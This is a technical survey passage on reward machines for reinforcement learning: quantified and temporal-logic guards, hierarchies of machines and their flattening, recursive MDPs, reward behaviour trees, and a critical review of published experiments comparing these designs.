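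The buffer makes the reward depend on history again, even when the machine state is known. *FORM* therefore adds one bit to the agent's state for each object under an "all" guard, recording whether the agent has seen that object. With six yellow checkpoints, the first machine state has 63 combinations of bits before the guard fires. The two later states bring the total to 65 configurations, as many as the ordinary machine has states. A tabular learner therefore gains nothing from the shorter description, but a neural network that receives the bits as input may generalise across them. A person also has only three transitions to check instead of 195.

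*FORM* also trains a separate policy for each machine state. It treats these policies as a team of agents taking turns, and divides the reward equally among the agents whose states the machine visited. Each agent learns with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that learns only from actions its current policy chose. The counterfactual update needs an off-policy learner, so *FORM* doesn't use it, and it gives no convergence proof for the resulting policies. With three machine states, it learns three policies instead of 65. Levina and colleagues (2025) point out that this compression leaves the agent without guidance about which subtask to do next, because one "all" guard covers every unordered subtask. Their coupled machines address this problem.

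To keep the machine deterministic, *FORM* requires that for any two transitions from one state to different states, some basic statement appear positively in one guard and negated in the other. This condition is stricter than Krug and Neider's check, but a program can verify it from the form of the guards alone. For example, if a state has one exit for "some blue" and another for "goal", one guard must also include the negation of the other, even if no checkpoint ever lies on the goal.

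First-order machines still need a labelling function, and it must be more detailed than before. At each step it must output which objects are present and their properties, for example that object 0 is present and yellow. To evaluate "all yellow", the machine also needs a complete list of yellow objects. If the list omits one, the guard fires too early.

Krug and Neider object to this dependence. They add that *FORM* cannot express "x lies in some interval" with unknown endpoints, because each interval needs its own predicate and there are infinitely many intervals. Both points are right, but arithmetic guards don't solve the problem that *FORM* addresses. A symbolic reward machine for "visit all six yellow checkpoints" would still need a state for each subset of visited checkpoints, and would need rewriting if a seventh appeared. Quantified guards help when the number of objects varies, and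 arithmetic guards help when the thresholds are unknown. A task such as bringing every patient a drink above 60 degrees would benefit from both.

### Guards from signal temporal logic

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) lets a guard refer to a stretch of time. Signal temporal logic, the logic with time limits that Bozkurt and colleagues use, gives each formula a robustness, a number that is positive when the formula holds and shows by how much. For "temperature above 60", the robustness at 65 degrees is 5. The robustness of two conditions joined by "and" is the smaller of their values, and for "or" it is the larger.

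A formula about the next ten steps has no definite robustness until those steps are over. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore compute an interval that must contain the final value, and an event occurs when the interval's lower end rises above a threshold or its upper end falls below one. Suppose the formula is "the temperature exceeds 60 at some point within ten steps". If the highest reading after four steps is 58, the lower end is −2 and the upper end is still unlimited, so no event occurs. If the fifth reading is 65, the lower end rises to 5 and an event occurs immediately.

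They use formulas as events for legibility, because compiling temporal logic into automata, as others have done, can produce large automata that obscure the original specification. In one of their tasks, a cart balancing a pole must go to a region on the left and then to one on the right, and some training runs got stuck on the left. They added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart stays left of centre for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. The formula fits on one line, while an ordinary machine reading only "left of centre" would need at least 300 states to count the steps. When several machines run side by side, the agent's reward is a weighted sum of their outputs, and the learner's state includes the current state of each machine.

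The labelling function has to read the entire history, instead of one step, to evaluate such formulas. Krug and Neider's objection to Zhou and Li therefore applies here too, because a complex enough formula could express the whole task and make the machine redundant.

It also means that the environment state and machine state together may no longer determine what happens next. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge this problem for formulas with long time windows. They recommend short windows for guards, add the robustness values to what the agent observes, and keep long formulas for judging complete episodes. These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. In their driving task, one event occurs when the agent's car has been too close to another for ten steps. The robustness over that window is the worst value in it, so it can be the same whether the last safe moment was one step ago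 or nine, although the event is much nearer in the second case. An ordinary machine with about ten states that count consecutive dangerous steps would make the reward Markovian again.

Bozkurt and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the timers inside the machine, but they must then cap the list of configurations. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues keep the machine small and train policies with proximal policy optimisation, which is not guaranteed to reach an optimal policy.

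## Definitions and equivalence results for machines that call other machines

A designer can also divide a task among several small machines that call each other, as a computer program calls its procedures. If no machine can call itself, directly or through others, an ordinary reward machine can express the same task, although it may need exponentially more states. Machines that can call themselves can express more tasks, but the convergence guarantees for learning with them are much narrower.

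### Call edges, contexts and the call stack

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues define a hierarchy of reward machines as a set of machines over the same events. One of them is the root, where the task starts and ends. Every edge between states specifies a machine to call, and the transition is complete only when that machine reaches an accepting state, which marks its goal. Each edge also has a guard, which they call its context. One machine, the leaf, consists of a single accepting state and returns immediately, so an edge that calls it is an ordinary transition. A rejecting state marks a dead end, and reaching one in any machine fails the whole task.

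In a crafting grid, an agent makes a book from paper and leather. To make paper, it gets sugar cane and then goes to a workbench. To make leather, it gets a rabbit and then goes to a workbench. The agent can make the paper and leather in either order and must then go to a table.

| Machine | From | To | Calls | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book (root) | start | has paper | Paper | no rabbit |
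| Book | start | has leather | Leather | none |
| Book | has paper | has both | Leather | none |
| Book | has leather | has both | Paper | none |
| Book | has both | done | leaf | table |
| Paper | start | has cane | leaf | sugar cane |
| Paper | has cane | done | leaf | workbench |
| Leather | start | has rabbit | leaf | rabbit |
| Leather | has rabbit | done | leaf | workbench |

The context "no rabbit" keeps the hierarchy deterministic. Without it, a label containing both sugar cane and a rabbit could start either call.

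A call starts only if the label satisfies both the call's context and the first guard of the called machine or, if that machine opens with another call, the first guard of the machine below it, and so on down to the leaf. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues call the combined formula the exit condition. At the start of the book task it is "sugar cane and no rabbit, or rabbit". If the context alone were enough, an empty label would satisfy "no rabbit" and commit the hierarchy to making paper before the agent had touched anything.

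When a call starts, the hierarchy pushes a record onto a call stack. The record contains the calling machine, the state in which it should resume, and the conditions attached to the call. When a machine reaches an accepting state, the hierarchy removes the top record and resumes the caller. If the caller is then in an accepting state too, the hierarchy removes the next record as well. A resumed machine does not read the label again, so the label that completes a called machine cannot also count towards the caller's next step.

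In the following run, [Book, has paper] stands for the record "resume Book in the state 'has paper'".

| Label | Stack changes | Active machine and state | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| sugar cane | push [Book, has paper]; push [Paper, has cane]; pop [Paper, has cane] | Paper, has cane | [Book, has paper] |
| workbench | push [Paper, done]; pop [Paper, done]; pop [Book, has paper] | Book, has paper | empty |
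| empty label | none | Book, has paper | empty |
| rabbit | push [Book, has both]; push [Leather, has rabbit]; pop [Leather, has rabbit] | Leather, has rabbit | [Book, has both] |
| workbench | push [Leather, done]; pop [Leather, done]; pop [Book, has both] | Book, has both | empty |
| table | push [Book, done]; pop [Book, done] | Book, done | empty |

The root is now in its accepting state with an empty stack, so the agent receives a reward of 1.

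*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (2024) uses the same name for a different construction, in which events form levels. Each higher-level event stands for a subtask with its own reward machine, which reads events from the level below. Groups of agents work together to make the higher-level event true.

### Flattening a hierarchy

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine. Two machines are equivalent if, on every sequence of labels, both accept, both reject, or both do neither. The reward in this setting is 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise, so equivalent machines also give the same rewards.

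The proof constructs the flat machine from the bottom up, two levels at a time. It replaces each call edge from u to v with a copy of the called machine, in which u replaces the initial state and v replaces the accepting state. Every call needs its own copy of the states in between, because the copy identifies where to resume, as the stack record did. The proof also adds the context of the call to the guards on the edges that leave u.

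Copying needs care when the called machine can return to its initial state. Suppose an errand calls a coffee machine under the context "no meeting", and the coffee machine goes back to its start if the cup spills. In the hierarchy, the context applies only to the first event of the call, but a plain copy would test "no meeting" again after every spill. The construction therefore adds a second initial state without the context and redirects all edges that return to the start to this state.

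For the book task, the hierarchy has 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 states, not counting the leaf. Its root makes four calls to Paper or Leather, and each call adds one in-between state, so flattening gives 5 + 4 = 9 states. Two of these can merge because both lead to "has both" at a workbench, which leaves 8. The hierarchy is therefore larger than the flat machine for this task alone, but other tasks, such as making a map, can reuse its Paper machine.

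A hierarchy can have far fewer states than the equivalent flat machine when it uses its parts many times. In Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' example for their size theorem, every machine has three states. The lowest reads a and then b, and each machine above calls the one below it twice. Flattening a machine joins two flattened copies of the one below at a shared middle state, so each level up doubles the number of states, minus one.

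| Levels | Hierarchy: states | Hierarchy: edges | Flat machine: states | Flat machine: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 17 | 16 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 1,025 | 1,024 |

A hierarchy with h levels has 3h states, while the equivalent flat machine has 2ʰ + 1. With ten levels, the task is to observe "a, then b" 512 times. No flat machine with fewer than 1,025 states can represent this task, because a different number of events remains at each of its 1,025 stages.

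The flat machine can be exponentially larger than the hierarchy, as the theorem shows, but it can also be smaller. For example, if each machine in a ten-level hierarchy has two states joined by a single call, the hierarchy has 20 states and the flat machine has two. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a hierarchy saves space when the machines on one level make more calls than there are machines on the level below.

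Calls of this kind therefore make machines more compact but do not add expressive power. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) uses the same doubling trick to show that MDPs built from parts that call each other without recursion can be exponentially smaller than the equivalent ordinary finite MDPs. The number of configurations does not shrink, however. A configuration is the active machine's state together with the call stack, and the ten-level hierarchy has 1,025 of them, one for each state of the equivalent flat machine. A learner that kept a separate table for each configuration would gain nothing from the 30-state description.

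### Why no machine may call itself

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues do not allow a machine to call itself, either directly or through other machines. Each machine can then appear in the stack at most once, so the stack's height cannot exceed the number of machines. A finite number of machines with a stack of limited height has finitely many configurations, so flattening always succeeds.

The theorem fails if even one machine can call itself. For example, a self-calling machine can handle the task "A some number of times, then B, then C the same number of times". In its start state, it finishes if it reads B and moves to a second state if it reads A. In the second state it calls itself, and when the call returns, it waits for a C and finishes. On A, A, B, C, C, each A triggers one call, and the machine needs one C after each call returns. The stack grows with the number of A's, and no ordinary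 reward machine can handle this task when that number is unbounded, as proved in the first section.

The ban also keeps the definition sound. If a machine called itself from its initial state, the exit condition for the call would be defined in terms of itself and never reach a guard that a label could satisfy.

Varricchione and colleagues note that, because of this ban, hierarchies cannot express every task that their pushdown reward machines can. The flattening theorem implies the stronger result that hierarchies cannot express any task outside the regular languages. A call stack adds expressive power only if it can grow without limit.

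### Calls as subtasks for the learner

Calls divide the learning problem into subtasks, and options are a standard tool for this. An option has a set of environment states in which it is available, a policy, and a stopping condition. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues derive two kinds of option from a hierarchy. A formula option, for an edge that calls the leaf, chooses ordinary actions until a label satisfies the guard. A call option, for an edge that calls any other machine, chooses further options until that machine reaches an accepting state.

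At each step the agent works down from its current place in the hierarchy. In the book task it might choose the call option for Paper, then the formula option for sugar cane, and then a move on the grid. Because circular calls are banned, the agent always reaches a formula option.

Each formula has a neural network that estimates the value of each action, with a reward of 1 when the formula holds. The networks all learn from one store of past steps, so a step taken on the way to the workbench also provides data for finding a rabbit, much as in a counterfactual update. The book task needs only four networks, for sugar cane, rabbit, workbench and table. Paper and Leather both use the workbench network.

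Each machine also has a network that estimates the value of its possible calls. If an option took k steps and earned a discounted reward r on the way, the target is

r + γᵏ × (the value of the best next option).

For example, if making paper took 12 steps and gave no reward, and the best next option has value 0.5, then with γ = 0.9 the target is 0.9¹² × 0.5 ≈ 0.14. The learner stores this experience only if the option reached its goal, because lower-level policies often fail early in training and storing those failures would make the higher-level values unstable. As a side effect, a subtask that keeps failing half the time gets the same higher-level value as one that always succeeds.

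The observed labels determine the hierarchy's transitions, even when the agent has chosen a different option. Suppose the agent has chosen Paper but steps on a rabbit before it finds sugar cane. The hierarchy starts the Leather machine, so the algorithm interrupts the Paper option and replaces it with the Leather one. The agent's running options then match the call stack, and the learner can use the experience for the option that the agent actually carried out.

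Reuse makes the ten-level example much easier to learn. Two formula policies, "reach a" and "reach b", serve all 1,024 events. A flat machine could also share these policies, but its high-level policy would still need to cover 1,024 non-terminal states, compared with 20 in the hierarchy.

Learning subtasks separately can produce a policy that is not optimal overall, as it can with ordinary machines. For example, the policy for "workbench" goes to the nearest workbench, even if one slightly farther away is next to the table that the agent needs afterwards. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues therefore claim only recursive optimality, meaning that each subtask is solved as well as possible on its own. With neural networks, they claim it holds only approximately.

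*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), earlier work by the same group, explains the problem another way: the agent can choose only among options, not single actions, so the best policy over options is generally not the best policy for the environment. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) proves that option Q-learning converges for hierarchies when the goal is the highest average reward per step. Under standard conditions, including that options have a non-zero chance of ending, the resulting policy is optimal among those that choose between the given options. The paper adds that optimality over all policies requires each option to be optimal for its subtask. The workbench example shows that this is not sufficient, since going to the nearest workbench is optimal for its subtask but can be suboptimal for the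 whole task.

### Allowing recursion

Hahn and colleagues study learning in recursive Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model problems whose parts may call themselves. A recursive MDP is a finite collection of component MDPs, each with entry and exit nodes. Some of a component's states are "boxes" that stand for another component or for the component itself. When the agent enters a box, the process adds the box to a stack and continues from the called component's entry. On reaching an exit, it removes the box from the stack and continues from the matching exit of that box in the caller. The resulting MDP has infinitely many states because the stack can grow without limit.

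They maximise the total reward and assume that the expected number of steps before stopping is finite under every policy. Discounting can enforce this, because a discount factor of λ is equivalent to stopping with probability 1 − λ at each step.

Even with this assumption, no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy earns more than a given amount. The proof encodes a known undecidable problem about automata with random transitions. The agent spells out an input word backwards by making nested calls, and the automaton processes the word as the calls return. Under stricter assumptions, including that the stack's expected height falls over time, a learner can approximate the optimal value to any chosen accuracy.

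Recursive Q-learning replaces the stack with a vector v, which lists the reward the agent can expect after leaving the current component by each exit, and learns values Q(s, v, a). While the agent is inside the component, the stack affects its future reward only through v, so the agent should behave the same way for any two stacks with the same v.

The errand from the previous section shows how this helps. One coffee cell is 5 steps from the agent and 10 from the office, the other is 6 steps from the agent and 5 from the office, and each step gives a reward of −1. In a component for "get coffee", the two cells are two exits, with future rewards of −10 and −5. The algorithm subtracts the lower number from both, giving 0 and 5, and adds it back in the caller's update. Inside the component, the nearer cell is worth −5 + 0 = −5 and the farther one −6 + 5 = −1, so the agent goes to the farther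 one and finishes the errand in 11 steps instead of 15.

If every component has a single exit, the list has one entry, which the subtraction turns into 0. The best action then doesn't depend on the stack, and the value of a call is the value of the called component plus the value of continuing after it returns. In one of Hahn and colleagues' examples, running a computing task on a fast server gives a reward of −1, and the server crashes with probability 0.4, in which case the task has to call itself again. If the agent always uses the fast server, the value x of the task satisfies x = −1 + 0.4x, so x ≈ −1.67 at any call depth.

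Hahn and colleagues prove that tabular Recursive Q-learning converges to the optimal values in the single-exit case, under the usual conditions on learning rates and on visits to every state and action. With several exits, they prove convergence only for deterministic problems with a learning rate of 1. This case is narrow because a deterministic process that always ends, whatever the agent does, can never repeat a situation. That excludes a grid where the agent can step back and forth, unless the state includes a step limit. For random environments with several exits, they state that convergence is not guaranteed. The list v can take infinitely many values, so their implementations round it or feed it to a neural network.

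They suggest context-free reward machines as an application. Their example is a robot that must reach a target without ever emptying its battery. Charging by one unit is a call, using a unit is a return, and the stack height is the battery level. They remark without proof that general recursive MDPs can capture any context-free requirement over a finite MDP. Varricchione and colleagues note that the proof is missing and leave the formal connection to their own machines for future work.

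The remark is plausible, because recursive MDPs are expressively equivalent to random processes with a stack. But the convergence theorem would still not apply, because it covers only components with a single exit. The robot may be in any cell of the grid when it uses up a unit of charge, and the component has to return the robot's position to its caller. On a 100-cell grid with a two-state machine, a component may need as many as 200 exits.

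Hahn and colleagues' demonstration also has several exits. The agent must reach the centre of a three-by-three grid by a sequence of moves that reads the same backwards, which is possible because pushing against a wall counts as a move. The neural version of Recursive Q-learning found an optimal strategy and a standard deep Q-network did not, but none of the convergence theorems covers the neural version.

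### Reward behaviour trees

Machines can also be combined without calling each other. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees and LLMs* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) places small reward machines at the leaves of a behaviour tree, a structure used to organise a robot's actions. At every step, a signal called a tick passes through the tree from the root, and each node it reaches returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node goes through its children in order until one does not succeed, and a fallback node goes through them until one does not fail.

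Each leaf machine has these three results as its states. The leaves that the tick reaches read the label and change state, while the others stay as they were. The reward is the sum of the outputs of the leaves reached. The last leaf reached also supplies an action mask, a list of the actions the agent may take next.

Their template gives each subtask three leaves. A completion leaf checks whether the subtask is complete, and a navigation leaf checks whether the agent is near the relevant object. Both output a reward when their condition becomes true and a penalty when it becomes false. An interaction leaf tests no condition and always returns "running", and its mask lets the agent handle the object. Suppose an agent carrying a key to a locked door drops the key beside it. At the next tick, the "has key" leaf changes from success to failure and outputs a penalty. The "near the key" leaf still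 succeeds, so the tick continues to the interaction leaf, whose mask lets the agent pick up the key. The tick does not reach the door's leaves until the agent has the key again.

Potteiger and colleagues compared such a tree with a hierarchy of reward machines that has similar reward logic. For three subtasks, the tree's leaves have 18 states and 36 edges in total, and the hierarchy has 13 states and 24 edges. The tree is easier to extend because a new subtask adds one branch of fixed size. In the hierarchy, a new subtask needs edges back to every earlier one in case the agent undoes earlier work, so the number of edges added grows with the number of subtasks.

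A tree of this kind adds no expressive power over an ordinary reward machine. Its leaves have finitely many combinations of states, and the current combination and the label determine the reward and the next combination. With three subtasks and two states per leaf, an equivalent ordinary machine needs at most 2⁹ = 512 states.

The policy that Potteiger and colleagues train takes the task and an observation of the environment as input, but not the states of the leaves. The reward can therefore depend on information the agent doesn't have, and the argument for the product MDP does not apply. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) addresses part of this problem by making the policy depend on which group of leaves is active. Its tree also runs branches in parallel, so it can reward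 progress on several computers in a network at the same time.

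## Experiments in which the learner is given the machine

The bounds in the earlier sections mostly describe worst cases. To see how fast a learner finds a good policy on a particular task, researchers write the machine themselves, give it to the learner with correct labels, and count the steps the learner needs. When the environment and reward stay the same, any difference in speed comes from the machine or the algorithm that uses it.

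| Study | Machine | Environments | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bester and colleagues | counters | letter grid, office | 40, 5 and 10 training runs |
| Varricchione and colleagues | stack | letter grid, mazes, deliveries, moving balls | 10 test episodes per checkpoint; main text gives no number of training runs |
| Levina and colleagues | coupled states | deliveries, office, moving balls, running robot | 10 training runs |
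| Krug and Neider | arithmetic guards | office, car between two hills | 20 test episodes per checkpoint |
| Roy and colleagues | clocks | taxi, frozen lake | 10 training runs |
| Lin and Zhang | random transitions | river, warehouse | 16 training runs |

Nearly all the tasks in these studies have a maximum length, so an ordinary reward machine could express them after unrolling. The most informative baseline is therefore a learner that has the unrolled machine and makes counterfactual updates, but only some of the studies include one.

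### Counters in a letter grid and an office

In the LetterEnv grid, the cell showing A turns into B after N visits. Bester and colleagues counted the steps each learner needed before its policy solved the task, averaged over 40 trials. One counting automaton covers every N, so the learner given it trained only once. The two other learners had ordinary reward machines with counterfactual updates, and one of them also received extra rewards for progress through the machine. Each of these two had a separate machine and a separately trained policy for each N. The learner with the counting automaton needed fewer steps than either.

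Bester and colleagues describe the task in two ways. In their worked example, including the automaton they draw, the task is N A's, a B and N C's. In their description of the experiment, it is N A's, a B, a C and N D's. It is unclear from the paper which version they ran, but this hardly affects the comparison, because one counter is enough for both and the longer version needs only one more machine state. Varricchione and colleagues later ran the shorter version with an updated release of the same code.

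Much of the gap comes from how the rivals were built. Suppose N is at most 10. An ordinary machine for one fixed N needs 2N + 1 non-terminal states, so ten separate machines have 120 states in total, and a learner on one machine gains nothing from what is learned on another. A single unrolled machine for all ten values has 21 states. With that machine, the counterfactual update would change the same reachable entries as the counting automaton's update after every step, so the two learners should be equally fast. The experiment measures how much learning slows when one task is split into many, and a designer who knows a limit on N can avoid that split.

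Bester and colleagues' office task comes closer to the fair comparison. The amount of mail is random, and the agent fails if it breaks a decoration or gets the number of coffees wrong. Each ordinary machine had one state for every combination of automaton state and counter values, up to a maximum amount of mail. Over five trials, the learner with counters still converged faster than both baselines in every case. This is puzzling, because unrolling the counters into states should not by itself slow down a learner that makes counterfactual updates. Bester and colleagues do not explain the gap. A difference in implementation could produce it, and five trials is a small sample.

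In the third experiment by Bester and colleagues, the agent had to collect exactly one item of mail and deliver it without breaking a decoration, a task that an ordinary reward machine can express. The learners used neural networks instead of tables and trained for 12,000 steps. Over ten trials, the counting learner and the ordinary one performed similarly. Bester and colleagues expected this because the two methods are the same when the counters stay at zero.

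### Stacks and counters on the same tasks

Varricchione and colleagues compared four learners on LetterEnv. Two had a pushdown machine, and of these one saw the full stack and the other only the top symbol. The other two had the counting automaton, one with plain Q-learning and the other with counterfactual updates. The top-symbol learner and the counterfactual learner both solved the task, though the counterfactual learner's performance varied more. The full-stack learner and the plain Q-learning learner improved only towards the end of training and did not catch up.

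This is because high counts are rare in this version of the environment, where the A cell changes with probability ½ at each visit. Only one episode in 16 has five or more A's, and one in 512 has ten or more, so a learner with a separate entry for every count rarely visits the entries for high counts. The top symbol shows only whether any C's remain to be collected, which is all the agent needs to know. Counterfactual updates solve the problem differently, by copying each step to every count, including those the agent has never reached.

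The gap was wider in the treasure mazes, where the agent must return along exactly the path it came by. On the 5 by 5 maze, the two stack learners and the plain counter learner succeeded. On the 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 mazes, only the learner that saw the top symbol succeeded. The counterfactual counter learner failed on all three mazes.

Varricchione and colleagues, who proposed the rival stack machine, wrote the base-4 counter encoding themselves. Move i contributes 4ⁱ times a value from 0 to 3 that encodes its direction, and the automaton reaches this amount by repeatedly adding 4. At i = 15, a move with value 3 takes about 805 million additions, which would take about 80 seconds at ten million additions a second. Episodes had a limit on elapsed time, which Varricchione and colleagues think probably cut the counter learners' episodes short. The counterfactual learner also had to loop over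 a number of counter values that grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

A different encoding would have avoided the additions. If paths have at most 20 moves, an automaton can use two counters for each move, each holding 0 or 1, and read the stored direction with its zero tests. It then needs 40 counters and about 40 states, but makes only one transition per step. This design limits path length, but so does any design once episodes have a time limit. The result is therefore weak evidence about how fast a counting automaton can run. It is better evidence about the effect of table size, because the full-stack learner had no arithmetic to do and also failed on the two larger mazes. A counter learner that sees the whole path needs a table about as large, and would probably have failed there too.

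By contrast, the learner that saw only the top symbol had at most 400 × 5 × 4 = 8,000 entries per machine state on the largest maze. It succeeded even though the convergence proof for Q-learning does not cover it.

A harder version adds several treasures. The agent first finds a safe location, then brings back each treasure along its own path, and then retraces its way from the safe location to the exit. Varricchione and colleagues left the counter learners out of this test because they expected the same explosion. The top-symbol learner solved both the 10 by 10 and the 20 by 20 maze, while the full-stack learner solved neither.

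In DeliverWorld, an event at the start of each episode fixes a sequence of places to visit on a 20 by 20 grid, such as a shopping mall and then a clothing store. There can be several places of each type. Varricchione and colleagues trained one group of agents with Q-learning and another with the hierarchical method for ordinary machines, adapted to stacks. In each group, one agent saw the top stack symbol, another saw the top two, and a third saw the full stack.

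With eight deliveries in both training and testing, the Q-learner that saw one stack symbol and the hierarchical agents that saw one or two became reliable. The Q-learner that saw the full stack stayed at the lowest possible score throughout. Exponential growth in the number of stacks is probably not the cause. If the machine pushes the whole sequence at the start, the stack can hold only the unfinished part of one of the available sequences, so m sequences give at most 8m non-empty stacks. Apparently, the training was still too short for an agent whose experience was split among that many stacks.

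In a second test the agents trained on four deliveries and then had to make eight. Only the hierarchical agents ended up completing the longer task reliably, though the Q-learners' scores rose during training. Varricchione and colleagues ran this test only with agents that saw the top one or two symbols of the stack. A table indexed by the full stack would have had no trained entries for the first half of the longer task, whereas the top symbol is the same whether three deliveries remain or seven.

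**Moving balls.** WaterWorld is a continuous arena of moving balls. In Varricchione and colleagues' version, the agent first touches eight balls numbered 2 to 9, and the machine pushes "odd" or "even" onto its stack for each. The agent then empties the stack by touching one of two other balls each time, depending on the top symbol. One agent used proximal policy optimisation with the machine. A second used the same algorithm without the machine, and a third had no machine but used a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next.

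On a 17 by 17 map, the agent with the machine succeeded almost at once. The recurrent agent improved but remained erratic, and the third agent improved only at the end. On a 20 by 20 map, the agent with the machine was reliable from about the twentieth training episode, and the other two never learned the task.

The competing agents had to discover the rule of the task and remember the eight parities, while the first agent received both from the machine. The experiment therefore shows how valuable the specification is, but not that a stack is the best way to write it. Because there are only eight balls, an ordinary reward machine with at most 765 states could track every possible stack. With only the top symbol visible to the policy, that machine would give the same training data as the pushdown one.

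### Subtasks in any order

Levina and colleagues compared their coupled machines with stronger baselines. These included Q-learning on the product (with and without counterfactual updates), the same hierarchical method, and DiRL, which learns a policy for each edge of a task graph and then chooses a route with a shortest-path algorithm. Each run lasted at most a million steps or 40 hours, and the results are medians over ten random seeds.

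In the delivery grids (10 by 10 cells, with two to eight boxes), the hierarchical method converged fastest with two boxes but failed with eight. QCoRM, the algorithm for coupled machines, found an optimal policy in both cases. The learners with counterfactual updates came next. DiRL learned a worse policy with two boxes and failed with eight.

Levina and colleagues report that the ordinary machines that their translation produces exceeded the available memory above five boxes. The agenda machine, which merges the duplicate states, ran with eight boxes. It is therefore the better comparison for testing the coupled design, and QCoRM outperformed it.

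The ranking was similar in the office task, which involves delivering coffee to between two and six offices. The agenda machine helped the counterfactual learners no more than the untidied one did. Offices, unlike boxes, stay on the map after a visit, so updates for every machine state remain valid and the agenda's information about which states are still reachable doesn't help.

The margin in the grids may partly reflect the learning rate, which Levina and colleagues list as 10⁻⁵ for tabular Q-learning. At that rate an entry needs about 69,000 updates to move halfway to a fixed target. The delivery grids are deterministic, so plain Q-learning could use a rate close to 1. A very low rate favours methods that make many updates per step, and those that make few might perform better with a higher one.

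Experiments in two continuous environments tested the same idea with neural networks. In an arena of moving coloured balls, the agent had to touch two to five of them in any order. QCoRM again learned fastest. An ablation replaced the part of its reward that depends on the length of the whole episode with a fixed reward for each ball. That version settled on worse solutions, as expected, because the agent no longer had a reason to slow down before one ball to reach the next sooner.

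Levina and colleagues attribute the gap between this reduced version and the counterfactual learners to the structure of the coupled machine. But the reduced version also earned a reward at every ball, while the counterfactual learners earned one only after the last, so some of the gap may come from the more frequent reward. Such rewards are easy to define in the coupled machine because each of its states has a single objective, though a designer could also add rewards for progress to an ordinary machine.

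In the second environment, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot runs along a line and had to reach several positions in any order. With three positions, QCoRM learned more slowly at first than the counterfactual learners, because it stores the steps that complete a subtask and learns from them only after the episode. With four, only QCoRM succeeded. Its running time grew linearly with the number of subtasks, while that of counterfactual updates grew exponentially.

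Hierarchies of machines bring a comparable benefit by letting the learner reuse small policies. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that, on a crafting grid and in a world of moving balls, learners converged faster with a handwritten hierarchy than with an equivalent flat machine. The task and rewards were the same in both cases, so the difference in speed comes from how the learner divides the task.

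### Arithmetic guards and clocks

Krug and Neider compared QSRM, their algorithm for given symbolic machines, with the standard algorithm for ordinary machines on a 15 by 11 office grid. One task required visiting three rooms in order, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Every 5,000 steps they paused training, scored the current policy over 20 episodes as a fraction of the best possible reward, and averaged the last ten such scores. An agent that completes only the first two stages scores 3/13, or about 0.23. Both algorithms reached 1, and their curves were identical for the same random seed, as Krug and Neider had expected.

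This is a good check that the implementation matches the theory, and it shows that guards over coordinates require no extra samples when the coordinates are right, but it could not have shown a gain. In a continuous version of the office, the neural variants of the two algorithms again gave identical results, good but not optimal. Q-learning without a machine did badly, and so did a neural network that received the last 100 states as input, although Krug and Neider judged 100 states enough to cover the task. The third environment is a modified Mountain Car in which the car must climb the right hill, stop in the valley and then climb the left hill. It shows that the method works with a standard simulator, but it has only a symbolic machine, so there is no comparison with an ordinary one.

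Roy and colleagues say that their method for timed machines has no direct rivals, and they tested variants of it over ten runs of up to 300,000 steps, on a taxi grid with 500 states and a slippery frozen lake with 64. In their cleanest experiment, the added counterfactual updates varied only the clock values and waiting times, not the machine state, so any gain must come from the reasoning about time. Returns rose and episodes became shorter, both with whole-unit clocks and with the regions and corners that approximate real time.

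The experiments also compared ways of representing time. On tasks that need long waits, the version with regions and corners often earned more than the whole-unit version. An ordinary reward machine earned less because its agent was not given the option to wait, and so could not meet a guard that demands a delay. An ordinary machine that counted whole time units, paired with an agent that could wait, would have matched the whole-unit timed machine exactly.

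In a further comparison, the taxi had to pick up its passenger after at least 12 time units and then meet two deadlines of 15 units each. An agent rewarded after each stage learned the task, while one rewarded only at the end failed to learn it reliably. Roy and colleagues present this as an advantage over automata that only accept or reject. But the two machines had the same states and guards and differed only in their rewards, so the experiment tests the effect of rewarding the agent more often.

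As in the taxi task, the learner visited only some of the product states on the frozen lake. In one lake task with regions and corners, it visited 5,763 of 2,242,368 states, and in the smallest task it visited 174 of 768. Roy and colleagues explain that most product states are unreachable under any policy. Learning took between 35 seconds and six minutes.

### Regret with random transitions

Lin and Zhang tested whether pooling experience across machine states helps in practice. Their test with an ordinary machine used RiverSwim, a chain of positions in which the agent swims against a current and earns a reward for visiting both ends in sequence. They compared their algorithm with two that Bourel and co-authors published in 2023 for ordinary machines. The chains had 5, 10 and 15 positions, with episodes of 10, 20 and 30 steps respectively.

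Ignoring constants and logarithms, one rival's regret bound is √H times Lin and Zhang's and the other's is √(HO) times theirs, where H is the episode length and O the number of positions. From the shortest chain to the longest, the first ratio rises from about 3 to 5 and the second from about 7 to 21, so the bounds predict a growing advantage for Lin and Zhang's algorithm. The observed regret followed this trend. The algorithms had similar regret on the shortest chain, and Lin and Zhang's had increasingly lower regret than its rivals as the chain grew.

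The warehouse simulations used grids of 3 by 3, 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 cells. The robot moved as intended with probability 0.7 and otherwise slipped sideways or stayed put. The algorithms that use the machine's structure outperformed a standard algorithm that ignores it, and their advantage grew with the size of the grid.

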